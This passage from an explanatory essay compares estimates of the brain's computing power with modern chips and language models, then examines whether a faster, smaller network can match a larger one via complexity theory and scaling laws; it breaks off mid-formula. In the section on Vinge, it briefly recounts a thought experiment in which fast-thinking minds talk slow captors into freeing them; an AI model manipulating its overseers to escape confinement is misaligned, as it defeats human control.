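The answer depends on what "as large" means. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that an earlier version of the estimate, scaled up by number of neurons, gave only 10¹³. Carlsmith considered scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found factors from 1,000 to 1,000,000. With the same figure for the retina, these factors give estimates for the whole brain from 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

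The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, adapt to changes in lighting and signal when something expected does not appear. Networks that predict the firing of its output cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gives this estimate limited weight because a network trained to imitate cells may use far more arithmetic than the cells' task requires.

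Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's specialized chips matched a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

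### Counting messages instead of sums

A processor waiting for data does no arithmetic, so a machine could equal the brain in FLOP/s and still run a brain-like network slowly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures communication. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, comes from a test in which a supercomputer searches a huge random network of points and counts how many links (edges) it follows per second. In the brain, the links are synapses, and each spike that crosses one counts as a traversal:

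- low estimate: 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 18 trillion TEPS
- high estimate: 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 2 spikes per second = 640 trillion TEPS

In November 2014 the best computer on this test was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with about 24 trillion TEPS. That was above the low estimate but only 1/27 of the high one.

This measure is useful because spikes carry almost all of the brain's long-distance messages, and counting messages is easier than deciding how many "operations" a neuron performs. The comparison is still rough, because points in the test have an average of 32 links each, while neurons have several thousand. It also ignores communication inside a neuron, and some researchers think a neuron's branches do much of its computing.

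AI Impacts also found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. Multiplying the brain's TEPS by that ratio gives the 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in Carlsmith's communication method. However, the ratio reflects how engineers designed those machines for other work, and the brain may have evolved a different one.

### The case for a single graphics card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues for much lower requirements in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ rather than 10¹⁵ and allows one FLOP per spike, which lowers the mechanistic estimate to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. He thinks the true requirement could be a hundred times lower still, because engineers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for silicon instead of imitating neurons.

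One of Byrnes's examples is a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A programmer struggled to make a perfect software imitation of it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was a thousand times faster. Less exact imitations had played the same games acceptably on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. The example shows that exact imitation can take far more computation than necessary, but not how much more it would take for a neuron, and Byrnes admits that he gives no justification for the factor of 100.

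In January 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, which does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run a human-level AI at human speed. The estimate assumed that people already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it efficient.

His argument about memory is more surprising. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities. Byrnes estimates from the size of language models that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold ten times as much, or about 10 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all of this about 100 times a second.

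In 2024 Byrnes raised the ceiling to 100 gigabytes, after a reader mentioned Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He kept the 75 per cent figure. But 100 gigabytes would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed, and the card could read that much only ten times per second. If the true figure is near the new ceiling, the case for one card is much weaker.

Jacob Cannell objected that compressed knowledge takes more computation to use. If builders have to provide memory for every synapse, Byrnes accepts that the machine may need 10 to 100 terabytes, or 35 to 350 Rubin chips. This disagreement affects the cost of the hardware more than the one about FLOP/s does.

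Yudkowsky has gone further than Byrnes, saying that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thought into a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts it, partly because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

### Neurons as networks

Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2015 blog post. He estimated the brain's computing power at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten million times Byrnes's upper limit.

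Most of the difference comes from the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its signals. Real dendrites can produce their own electrical spikes, unlike the passive cables in simple models. These spikes strengthen signals in neighbouring branches and may cause the whole cell to fire. Dettmers therefore treats each neuron as a small convolutional network, which combines nearby inputs using small grids of weights. The smallest cells of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, get grids of 60 weights (3 branches × 4 dendrites × 5 time steps), while its large Purkinje cells get grids of about 50,000.

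The total works out to 12.5 billion FLOP/s per neuron, compared with about a million at the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Dettmers considers the total a lower bound because it leaves out learning, proteins, changes in gene activity and non-neuronal cells.

Two of Dettmers's assumptions are doubtful. He assumes that most neurons receive inputs and fire 50 to 1,000 times per second, while Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1. He also attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum. Byrnes thinks that the cerebellum exists largely to compensate for slow nerve signals. If so, a machine with fast signals would not need most of the computation that Dettmers counted.

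His comparison between neurons and networks has held up better. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested it on a detailed computer model of a large cell from the rat cortex. They fed the model thousands of random inputs, recorded its responses, and trained artificial networks to predict them. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) reports that a network needed seven layers of 128 units each to imitate the cell successfully. For the simplest kind of model neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold, a single unit in one hidden layer was enough.

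A rough calculation shows why this could raise the brain's total so much. It counts only the weights between the seven layers and assumes that the network runs once per millisecond:

- 6 × 128 × 128 = about 98,000 weights
- 98,000 weights × 2 FLOP × 1,000 runs per second = about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP/s per neuron
- 2 × 10⁸ × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The real network also processes the neuron's many inputs and their recent history. Carlsmith notes that using the network for every neuron could require about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

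Much of the complexity comes from NMDA receptors, proteins that sharply amplify the current when enough signals arrive together. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) reports that a network with one hidden layer could imitate the cell when these receptors were removed from the model.

Human neurons may be more complicated than rat neurons. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Ido Aizenbud and colleagues of 12 human and 12 rat cells. The researchers ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell, then trained the same three-layer network to predict when each would spike. The network did worse on the human cells, and the surface area of a cell's dendrites was the best single predictor of how much it struggled. However, the scores depend on the network chosen, and the cell models left out some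 electrical channels found in living cells.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) instead addresses the question by training a simulated rat neuron, adjusting the strengths and positions of its synapses until it could classify images and sounds. The same cell could solve 10-bit parity, which means determining whether a string of ten ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. A simple threshold neuron cannot do this, because changing any one digit reverses the answer.

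In July 2026, *Science* published what Scientific American describes as the first direct evidence in living animals that dendrites can compute independently of the cell body. Mesa (2026) reports in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* that the researchers recorded voltages in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

These studies make it hard to defend the view that a neuron only adds up its inputs, but they are much weaker evidence for 10²¹ FLOP/s. The size of an imitating network depends on how well that type of network suits the job, and another design may need far less computation. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a model that keeps the standard equations for the cell body and uses a small trained network only for the currents arriving from the dendrites. It closely matched the voltage of a detailed neuron model with moderate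 extra computation. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) argues more generally that a neuron's apparent complexity changes with the scale of observation, just as a coastline gets longer when measured with a shorter ruler.

A neuron that can solve parity may do something simpler most of the time. The hardware needed to equal the brain depends on how much of a neuron's ability the brain's tasks use, and none of these experiments measured that.

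### A workshop in 1992

Researchers had the same argument in August 1992, when Thinking Machines Corporation, which built Hillis's parallel computers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge (1993) recalls in *Technological Singularity* that the participants generally agreed that a mind could run on something other than a brain, but argued about how powerful the brain's hardware was.

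One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons were far more capable than most people believed, in which case the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion.

The highest and lowest guesses differed by a factor of ten million, the same ratio as between Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's. Three decades of neuroscience have barely narrowed the range, but computers have improved so much that the largest are now fast enough for nearly all of it.

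### Brain, chip, cluster and model

The table compares the brain with one Rubin chip, a cluster of 100,000 of them (a round number chosen for illustration), and Kimi K3 running on Cerebras wafers at 1,000 tokens per second. The communication and power figures for Rubin assume 20 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 2 kilowatts per chip. Those for Kimi K3 are upper limits, since many large models use only some of their weights for each token.

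| | Human brain | One Rubin chip | 100,000 Rubin chips | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith), 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 × 10²¹ | up to 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Connections | 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses | room for 0.58 trillion weights | room for 57,600 trillion weights | about 3 trillion weights |
| Communication (connections used per second) | 18 to 640 trillion | 40 trillion | 4 million trillion | up to 3,000 trillion |
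| Power | 20 watts | 2 kilowatts | 200 megawatts | up to 2.7 megawatts, shared among many users |

Machines passed the likelier estimates for arithmetic first. By 2020 a single V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000, could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, equal to Moravec's estimate. The Fugaku supercomputer in Japan did 4 × 10¹⁷, more than the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Single chips reached Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ in about 2022, according to a figure from Cannell that Byrnes quotes, and one Rubin chip now does 35 times as much. Matching Dettmers's estimate would take about 31,000 Rubins, so a large cluster exceeds even that. The Rubin figures are for four-bit numbers, which may be too coarse for some models of neurons.

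Whether a machine has more memory than the brain depends on what the brain stores. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes. The largest supercomputers of 1998 had about one terabyte, while five racks of Rubin chips now hold 100. A single Rubin chip holds nearly three times Byrnes's figure of 100 gigabytes.

Sequoia had passed the low estimate for communication by 2014. At the assumed bandwidth, one Rubin also passes it, and 16 of them match the high estimate. This comparison favors the chips, because reading weights from memory in a fixed order is easier than following links through a random network. Links between chips are also slower than each chip's own memory. Dettmers pointed out that because of these slower links, some of the world's top supercomputers would train a network more slowly than a desktop computer.

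The brain still uses far less power than a Rubin chip, 20 watts against 2 kilowatts, but the two are much closer in power per operation. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it gets 50 trillion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 17.5 trillion for the Rubin. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, the chip would be 35 times as efficient as the brain, and at the top the brain would be nearly 300 times as efficient as the chip.

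No model of publicly known size has nearly as many connections as the brain. The brain has 33 to 333 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their leading models secret, and the figures that circulate, such as the 1.8 trillion weights often given for GPT-4 in 2023, are rumours. If a synapse on a branching dendrite does more than a single weight can, the real gap is wider. But if Byrnes is right that the brain uses about a thousand synapses to store each bit, a model with far fewer connections could hold as much knowledge as the brain.

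Kimi K3 is a small network compared with the brain, but at 1,000 tokens per second it may use its weights up to 3,000 trillion times per second, nearly five times AI Impacts' highest figure for the brain.

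## When speed can replace size in principle

Whether a network can make up for having fewer connections by using them more often is partly a mathematical question. People were already arguing about it, with a dog as one early example, long before large language models existed.

### A thousand years of a dog's life

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguishes two ways a machine might surpass people. The first, which he calls weak superhumanity, is speed alone. He asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. A year of planning would feel like about half a minute to the captors, and over several such years the prisoners could surely find a way to talk themselves free.

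Strong superhumanity would take more than a faster clock. Vinge finds it hard to describe, so he imagines a dog whose mind runs enormously fast and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

Vinge plainly expects the answer to be no, though he allows that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. He gives no argument and relies on the reader's intuition. The dog in his example can store what it learns only in its own brain, and elsewhere in the essay Vinge worries about the same limit in people. He writes that a mind whose capacity never grows could not live forever, because within a few thousand years it would be more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person.

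### Twenty poodles

In October 1997, while writing a paper on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked an email list whether a human or a dog brain would become superintelligent if it ran fast enough. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) argues that even dogs could perform at the level of a genius, and describes how.

The recipe uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a long tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol, and a small mechanism that reads one square at a time. A short table of rules determines what the mechanism writes in that square, which way it moves and which rule it applies next. Some Turing machines, called universal, can read a description of any other Turing machine from the tape and imitate it. With enough tape and time, a universal machine can run any program that a computer can run.

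In Bostrom's thought experiment, a trainer spends a few months teaching twenty poodles the basic operations. The dogs see coloured lights as input and push with a paw to give the output. A very powerful computer then runs copies of their brains, which work on a simulated tape. The instructions are on one side of the tape, so the dogs don't have to remember them. Dogs get bored and make mistakes, but rarely all at once, so the majority's choice counts as the output. Any dog that disagrees gets a simulated electric shock. The tape contains either a general-purpose program for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

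Finney (1997), replying in *Re: Genius dogs*, objects that the recipe assumes the hard part, a superintelligent program. He argues that anyone who had one could run it more easily on a computer, and that the interesting question is how difficult it would be to write. He adds that fast dogs could create a superintelligence without being one. Yudkowsky (1997) also replies that a human, dog, robot or computer can carry out the steps, but "it's the program that's intelligent or not". Sandberg (1997) compares the dogs to neurons, which are not intelligent either. He argues that speeding up a mind lets it solve more problems in a given time but does not improve its solutions, so the copied dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

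Bostrom agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and called his own post rather silly. He still thought a program for general intelligence might be short enough to write on the back of an envelope. A person who had learned it and could think a million times faster would then be a superintelligence. He suggested that nobody had found the program because it would be far too inefficient to use.

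Members of the list also disagreed, without evidence on either side, about whether an average person with unlimited time could arrive at general relativity. Finney thought they never would, and suggested testing this by giving someone unlimited time to solve hard problems from Mensa tests. Sullivan (1997) thought they might, but that a dog could not because its hardware was too limited.

Vinge and Bostrom can both be right, because the dog has a different job in each example. Vinge's dog has to store all its knowledge and skills in its own brain. Bostrom's dogs are only processors, while the tape stores the program and every intermediate result. Simulating a genius's brain would require a tape with at least 100 trillion entries, one for each synapse. A dog that handled one entry per second would take 3.2 million years to go through them once. A faster dog would finish sooner but need just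 as much tape.

### Fewer processors or fewer weights

The builder of an artificial network has the same two things to economise on. A machine can have fewer processing units, or it can store fewer weights. Suppose that the reference network, with 500 billion weights and 20 steps per second, runs on a machine with a million processing units. Two smaller machines have a tenth as many units, each ten times as fast:

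| | Full machine | Fewer processors | Fewer processors and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing units | 1 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Multiplications per second by each unit | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Weights stored | 500 billion | 500 billion | 50 billion |
| Memory at four bits per weight | 250 gigabytes | 250 gigabytes | 25 gigabytes |
| Steps per second | 20 | 20 | 200 |

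The machine in the middle column can reproduce the full machine's work exactly. Each of its units does the jobs of ten slow units, one after another. It computes the first slow unit's result, stores it, loads the next set of weights, and repeats until all ten are done. The machine keeps the old values until every job that depends on them is finished, and moves on to the next layer only after that. If it also adds numbers in the same order, so that the rounding agrees, the final answer matches to the last digit.

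This works only if the machine can store every weight and intermediate value and its memory can deliver them in time. Going through 250 gigabytes 20 times per second means reading 5 terabytes per second. If the memory could deliver only a tenth of that, the machine would manage 2 steps per second, however fast its processors were. A Rubin chip meets both conditions, since it has 288 gigabytes of memory and, at 20 terabytes per second, could read the whole network 80 times per second. Its multiplying units already take turns in this way.

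Nothing similar holds for the machine in the last column, because it runs a different network, and there is no general method for compressing 500 billion arbitrary weights into 50 billion. At four bits per weight, the large network's weights take up 2 trillion bits and the small one's take up 200 billion. That allows 2 to the power of 2 trillion possible large networks, far too many for each to have its own small counterpart. Many of the large networks behave alike, so the loss is smaller than this count implies, and a small network may do a particular job just as well. How much information a trained network stores in each weight has to be measured by experiment.

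### What extra memory makes possible

A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in at most 2 to the power of *m* different states. Without new input, it repeats itself forever once it returns to an earlier state. With 40 bits and a billion steps per second, it must start repeating within about 18 minutes. With 100 bits it could take 40 trillion years, so real machines seldom run long enough to go through all their states.

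The space hierarchy theorem (1965), in which "space" means memory, sets a stronger limit. A machine with more memory can solve some problems that a machine with less memory cannot, however long or fast the smaller one runs. The proof constructs such a problem. The larger machine receives the description of a program that uses little memory, runs the program on that same description, and gives the opposite answer. Every small-memory program therefore gives the wrong answer when the input is its own description. The larger machine needs its extra memory to simulate the program and to detect whether it is stuck in a loop.

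The usual version of the theorem applies only when the smaller amount of memory becomes a vanishing fraction of the larger as problems grow, so it doesn't cover a fixed tenfold cut. A sharper version, which counts memory in exact bits, does cover it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that speed can replace memory, but because the proof uses an artificial problem, it doesn't identify any ordinary mental task for which a tenth of the memory is too little.

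### Doing a long calculation in a small space

A recent result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that a calculation of *t* steps never needs more than roughly √(*t* log *t*) units of memory. For fifty years the best general bound had been *t* ÷ log *t*. Leaving out constant factors, the new bound lowers the limit for a calculation of a trillion steps from 25 billion units of memory to about 6 million.

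The idea behind the proof is that "you can reuse space, but you can't reuse time", as Williams put it in Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025). Williams cuts the calculation into blocks of *b* steps. Each block needs the results of only a few earlier blocks, which need the results of others before them, so the final answer is at the root of a branching tree. The obvious way to evaluate the tree is to keep a result at every level, and this saves nothing. Williams uses a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz, which adds new values on top of old ones in memory that is already full and recovers the old ones afterwards. It also works out the same blocks again and again instead of storing them. The memory needed is then about:

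- *b* + (*t* ÷ *b*) × log *b*

The first term grows with block length and the second shrinks, so the best compromise is a block of about √(*t* log *t*) steps, which gives the theorem.

The simulation doesn't let a small, fast machine do a large machine's work at a reasonable speed, because the recalculation takes an extraordinary amount of time. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) gives a version whose running time is exponential in the square root of *t*. For a trillion steps, that is roughly 2 to the power of a million, a number with about 300,000 digits, and making the machine ten times faster removes only one of those digits.

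The saving also applies only to working memory. When Williams extends the result to circuits, the circuit's description is part of the input, which the machine can consult without it counting towards the memory used. A network's weights are a description of this kind. The theorem could reduce the working memory needed for one pass through the reference network, but the machine would still have to read 500 billion weights from storage.

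A less important restriction is that Williams proved the theorem for Turing machines with several tapes and could not extend it to every machine that can jump to any place in memory. The theorem still holds when the machine can work out its jumps in advance, as it can for a simple network that uses all its weights in a fixed order. Williams (2026) announced further extensions with Danil Sibgatullin in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*.

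### One fast processor against many slow ones

Speed has one clear advantage over numbers. If a thousand processors finish a job in a million rounds, a single processor with access to the same memory can do their work in turn and finish in about a billion steps. The reverse is not always possible, because a thousand slow processors cannot divide up a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

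*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. Many blanks in an easy puzzle can be filled in independently, so several people could work on it at once, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but only the stack gets finished sooner with more helpers.

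A problem is parallel if larger cases need only a few more rounds of work, given a reasonable number of extra processors. Adding up numbers is parallel, since a million numbers take only 20 rounds when the processors add them in pairs. A problem that is not parallel in this sense is inherently serial. One likely example is predicting Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so there is probably no general way to predict the row many steps ahead without working through the steps in between. Billiard balls bouncing off one another can also imitate a computer.

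This matters for language models because nearly all of them are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. One pass through a transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps, and widening the layers does not add any. A shallow network can sometimes replace a deep one, but it may need exponentially more units. Writing out reasoning adds steps because each token depends on the earlier ones. Diffusion models also run a network many times, removing noise in each round to produce an output, but Liu and colleagues prove that they are still limited to parallel problems if the network has a fixed depth.

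Their argument assumes that some problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it, and similar beliefs have turned out to be wrong. Many people thought memory savings as large as Williams's were impossible until he proved otherwise. Theorists also widely believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic puzzles need time that grows exponentially with their size. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) builds on methods that recently refuted it. Even if the assumption is true, it concerns the hardest cases. A parallel method may still solve most cases in practice, or give a close enough answer.

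If the assumption holds and both machines have the same memory, ten times the speed helps more than ten times the processors on some tasks.

### Learning the same thing twice

Jacob Cannell, who argued that the brain's slow parts save energy, has also pointed out that a fast learner with a very small memory cannot keep what it has learned, so it ends up using all its computing power to relearn the same things.

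An invented example gives a sense of the cost. Two learners do a job that draws equally often on 1,000 facts. Learning a fact takes an hour at normal speed, and using it takes a second. One learner works at normal speed and has room for all 1,000. The other is ten times as fast but has room for only 100, so nine times out of ten it has to relearn the fact it needs:

- large memory: 1 second per use
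- small memory: 0.9 × 360 seconds + 0.1 seconds = about 324 seconds per use

The fast learner would have to be more than 3,200 times as fast as the other one to keep up. If the job used the same few facts over and over, the fast learner would seldom need to relearn anything, and its speed would be an advantage. It also needs a source to relearn from, so a fact that came from a single conversation may be lost permanently.

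Cannell's learner and Williams's simulation both use extra time to make up for a lack of storage. The simulation always gets the right answer because it can use the original input to recompute anything it has discarded, but a learner in the world isn't guaranteed to get the right answer.

### A small network with a large notebook

A small language model that can write notes falls between Vinge's dog, which had no notebook, and Bostrom's dogs, which had an unlimited one. A theorem describes the best case for such a model. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) proved that one transformer of fixed size can run any program if its context window, the stretch of text it can look back on, is long enough. Fixed-size transformers with a window of *s* tokens can solve exactly those problems that a Turing machine can solve with about *s* squares of tape. A longer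 window therefore extends the range of problems they can solve without adding weights.

In their construction, the window works like a queue. The transformer reads the oldest token, writes an updated version at the end and moves on to the next, so the tape's contents keep circulating. This is slow because a single change may have to wait for the whole tape to come round. A program that takes a million steps on 10,000 squares could need 10 billion tokens, or 58 days at 2,000 tokens per second. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the wait. If each step took 10 tokens instead of 10,000, the same program would finish in 83 minutes. However, the transformer may need more layers or more attention heads (the parts that retrieve information from earlier tokens) to make the overhead that small, so some of the speed comes from making the network larger.

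In these proofs, the mathematicians chose the transformer's weights by hand, and the text in the window supplies the program. Li and Wang point out that the transformer could instead carry out Levin's universal search, which tries every possible program and gives shorter ones more time. This is close to what Bostrom hoped to fit on an envelope, and it is inefficient, as he expected. The search is slower than the best program for the problem by a constant factor, which doubles with every bit of that program's length and reaches about 10³⁰ for a program of only 100 bits.

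Real models also have windows of fixed length. *Position* (2026) argues that their ability to handle inputs of any length therefore depends on the surrounding software, which selects what to keep in the window and what to bring back later. Lengthening the window for each longer input produces a series of different systems, not one universal machine.

Suppose the network with 50 billion weights runs at 200 steps per second, writes one token per step and has good software for managing its notes. In principle, it could match the network with 500 billion weights by storing the larger network's weights in its notes and doing the multiplications in writing. At one token per weight, which is optimistic, it would take 79 years to reproduce a single step that the larger network completes in a twentieth of a second.

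Notes work much better when a task needs only a few of them. A network that has never stored a chemical's boiling point can look it up quickly, which also avoids the relearning that Cannell describes. A skill that depends on billions of weights at once is harder to replace, because no short passage of text contains it.

### Using the extra speed to search

The small network can also use its speed to make more attempts. It can answer ten times in the time the large network takes to answer once. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With a chance of 0.1 per cent per attempt, ten attempts give about 1 per cent. The network also needs a way to tell which attempt is right, which is easy for a finished Sudoku but hard for a new theory of physics.

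Speed can replace size on some problems because they need little memory but a lot of time. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a program can search for a solution while storing little more than the current position. A small, fast machine is at no disadvantage if that position fits in its memory. But the number of possible move sequences grows so quickly with their length that extra speed helps only a little. With two choices at every move, a program that runs ten times as fast can look only about three moves further ahead in the same time.

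## What it means for a network's power to be nonlinear in its size

A quantity is linear in a network's size if a tenth of the size gives a tenth of the quantity. The size objection is that ability is not linear in this sense. But "a tenth of the ability" has no meaning until someone chooses a way to measure ability, and whether ability is linear in size can depend on that choice.

Suppose a large network gets 98 per cent of an exam right and a small one gets 90 per cent. The small network's mark is about a twelfth lower, but it makes five times as many mistakes. If the pass mark is 95 per cent, only the large network passes.

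People will agree on which network did better, whichever measure they use. If the small network catches up with the large one when it runs ten times as fast, it catches up in both marks and mistakes. Whether speed can replace size therefore depends on how much extra computation the small network needs to match the large one's score, not on the shape of the curve of performance against size.

### Possible connections

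One argument for a steep curve is that the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of units. Among *n* units there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so 10 units can form 45 pairs and 100 units can form 4,950. Metcalfe's law, named after Ethernet co-inventor Robert Metcalfe, applies the same arithmetic to communication networks. Under this law, a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, because each new telephone subscriber gives every existing one another person to call.

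The law is doubtful even for telephones, because people don't value all their possible calls equally. Suppose each subscriber's second most useful contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Going from a million subscribers to ten million then multiplies the total value by about 12, not by the 100 that the law predicts.

The analogy is weaker still for brains, because a possible connection does nothing until it exists. The brain's 86 billion neurons could form 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs, but even the highest estimate of its synapses is 10¹⁵, or fewer than one for every three million pairs. If neurons in a larger brain had the same number of synapses each, the total would grow in proportion to the neurons, not to their square. (Whether ability follows neuron counts across species is a separate question.)

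If every unit in one layer of an artificial network connects to every unit in the next, the network's size, measured in weights, grows with the square of the number of units. Two layers of 1,000 units have a million weights between them, and two layers of 10,000 have 100 million. If ability also grew with the square of the number of units, it would be proportional to the number of weights, and the size objection would be wrong.

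Counting possibilities can support almost any curve relating a network's size to its power. If each neuron is either firing or silent, *n* neurons have 2ⁿ possible patterns, so one extra neuron doubles the total, though nobody thinks it doubles the brain's ability.

### Prediction error

The best-measured curve is for loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this scaling law:

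*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the loss after training.
- *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited training.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants chosen to fit the results, as is *E*.

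The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Cutting the weights tenfold changes only the middle term:

- 70 billion weights: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94
- 7 billion weights: 1.69 + 0.183 + 0.163 = 2.04

Returns diminish, because enlarging the network tenfold instead, to 700 billion weights, would lower the loss by only 0.045. But the same cut looks mild or drastic depending on how one expresses it:

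| Measure | 70 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.94 | 2.04 (5 per cent higher) |
| Loss above the floor *E* | 0.25 | 0.35 (40 per cent higher) |
| Typical probability given to the correct next token | 14.4 per cent | 13.1 per cent |
| Probability given to a whole passage of 100 tokens | 20,000 times the small network's | 1/20,000 of the large network's |

The last row follows from the first, because a gap of 0.1 per token adds up to about 10 over 100 tokens, and *e*¹⁰ is about 20,000.

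Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the constants by refitting the law to 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding the constants had made the fit worse. With their constants, the tenfold cut still raises loss by 0.10, from 1.97 to 2.07. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the weight counts were ambiguous by up to 15 per cent, but this barely affected the fitted constants or the advice to train on about 20 tokens per weight.

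However, whether longer training could make up for the cut depends on which set of constants is used. With the original constants, the small network could match the large one by training on 28 times as much text, but with the refitted constants no amount of text would be enough, because removing the whole data term would lower the loss by only 0.075.

A newer law makes the cut look more expensive. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raise the sum of the two middle terms to a power *k*:

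*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

When *k* is 1, this formula is the same as the 2022 one. When *k* is below 1, extra weights help more if there is also more training text. The best fit to the team's 134 training runs was *k* = 0.31. The fitted formula predicts that cutting Chinchilla's size tenfold raises loss from about 1.77 to 1.95. The 2022 formula, fitted to the same runs, predicts a rise from 1.97 to 2.10. Both results are long extrapolations, since the largest network used in the fit had 2.15 billion weights. When the team tested the formulas on three larger runs, the new one was off by an average of 0.7 per cent and the old one by 5.2 per cent, an error about as large as the effect of the tenfold cut. On the original Chinchilla data, however, the two formulas predict about equally well.

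No single fit deserves much trust far beyond its data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of training computation in each set. Estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss then differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between equally good fits. All of these formulas have diminishing returns built in, and the measurements support that shape within the range tested. It is much less certain how much performance would fall if today's largest networks were made ten times smaller.

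A large network also needs suitable training. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights of an earlier model, Gopher, but was trained on about four times as much text, using the same amount of computation. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes early flagship models such as Gopher and GPT-3 as undertrained, with only one or two tokens of text per weight. Looped models, which reuse their weights, require a separate scaling law.

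### Long tasks

A small difference in reliability can become a large difference in the length of task that a network can finish. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. The length at which success falls to a chosen level *s* is then:

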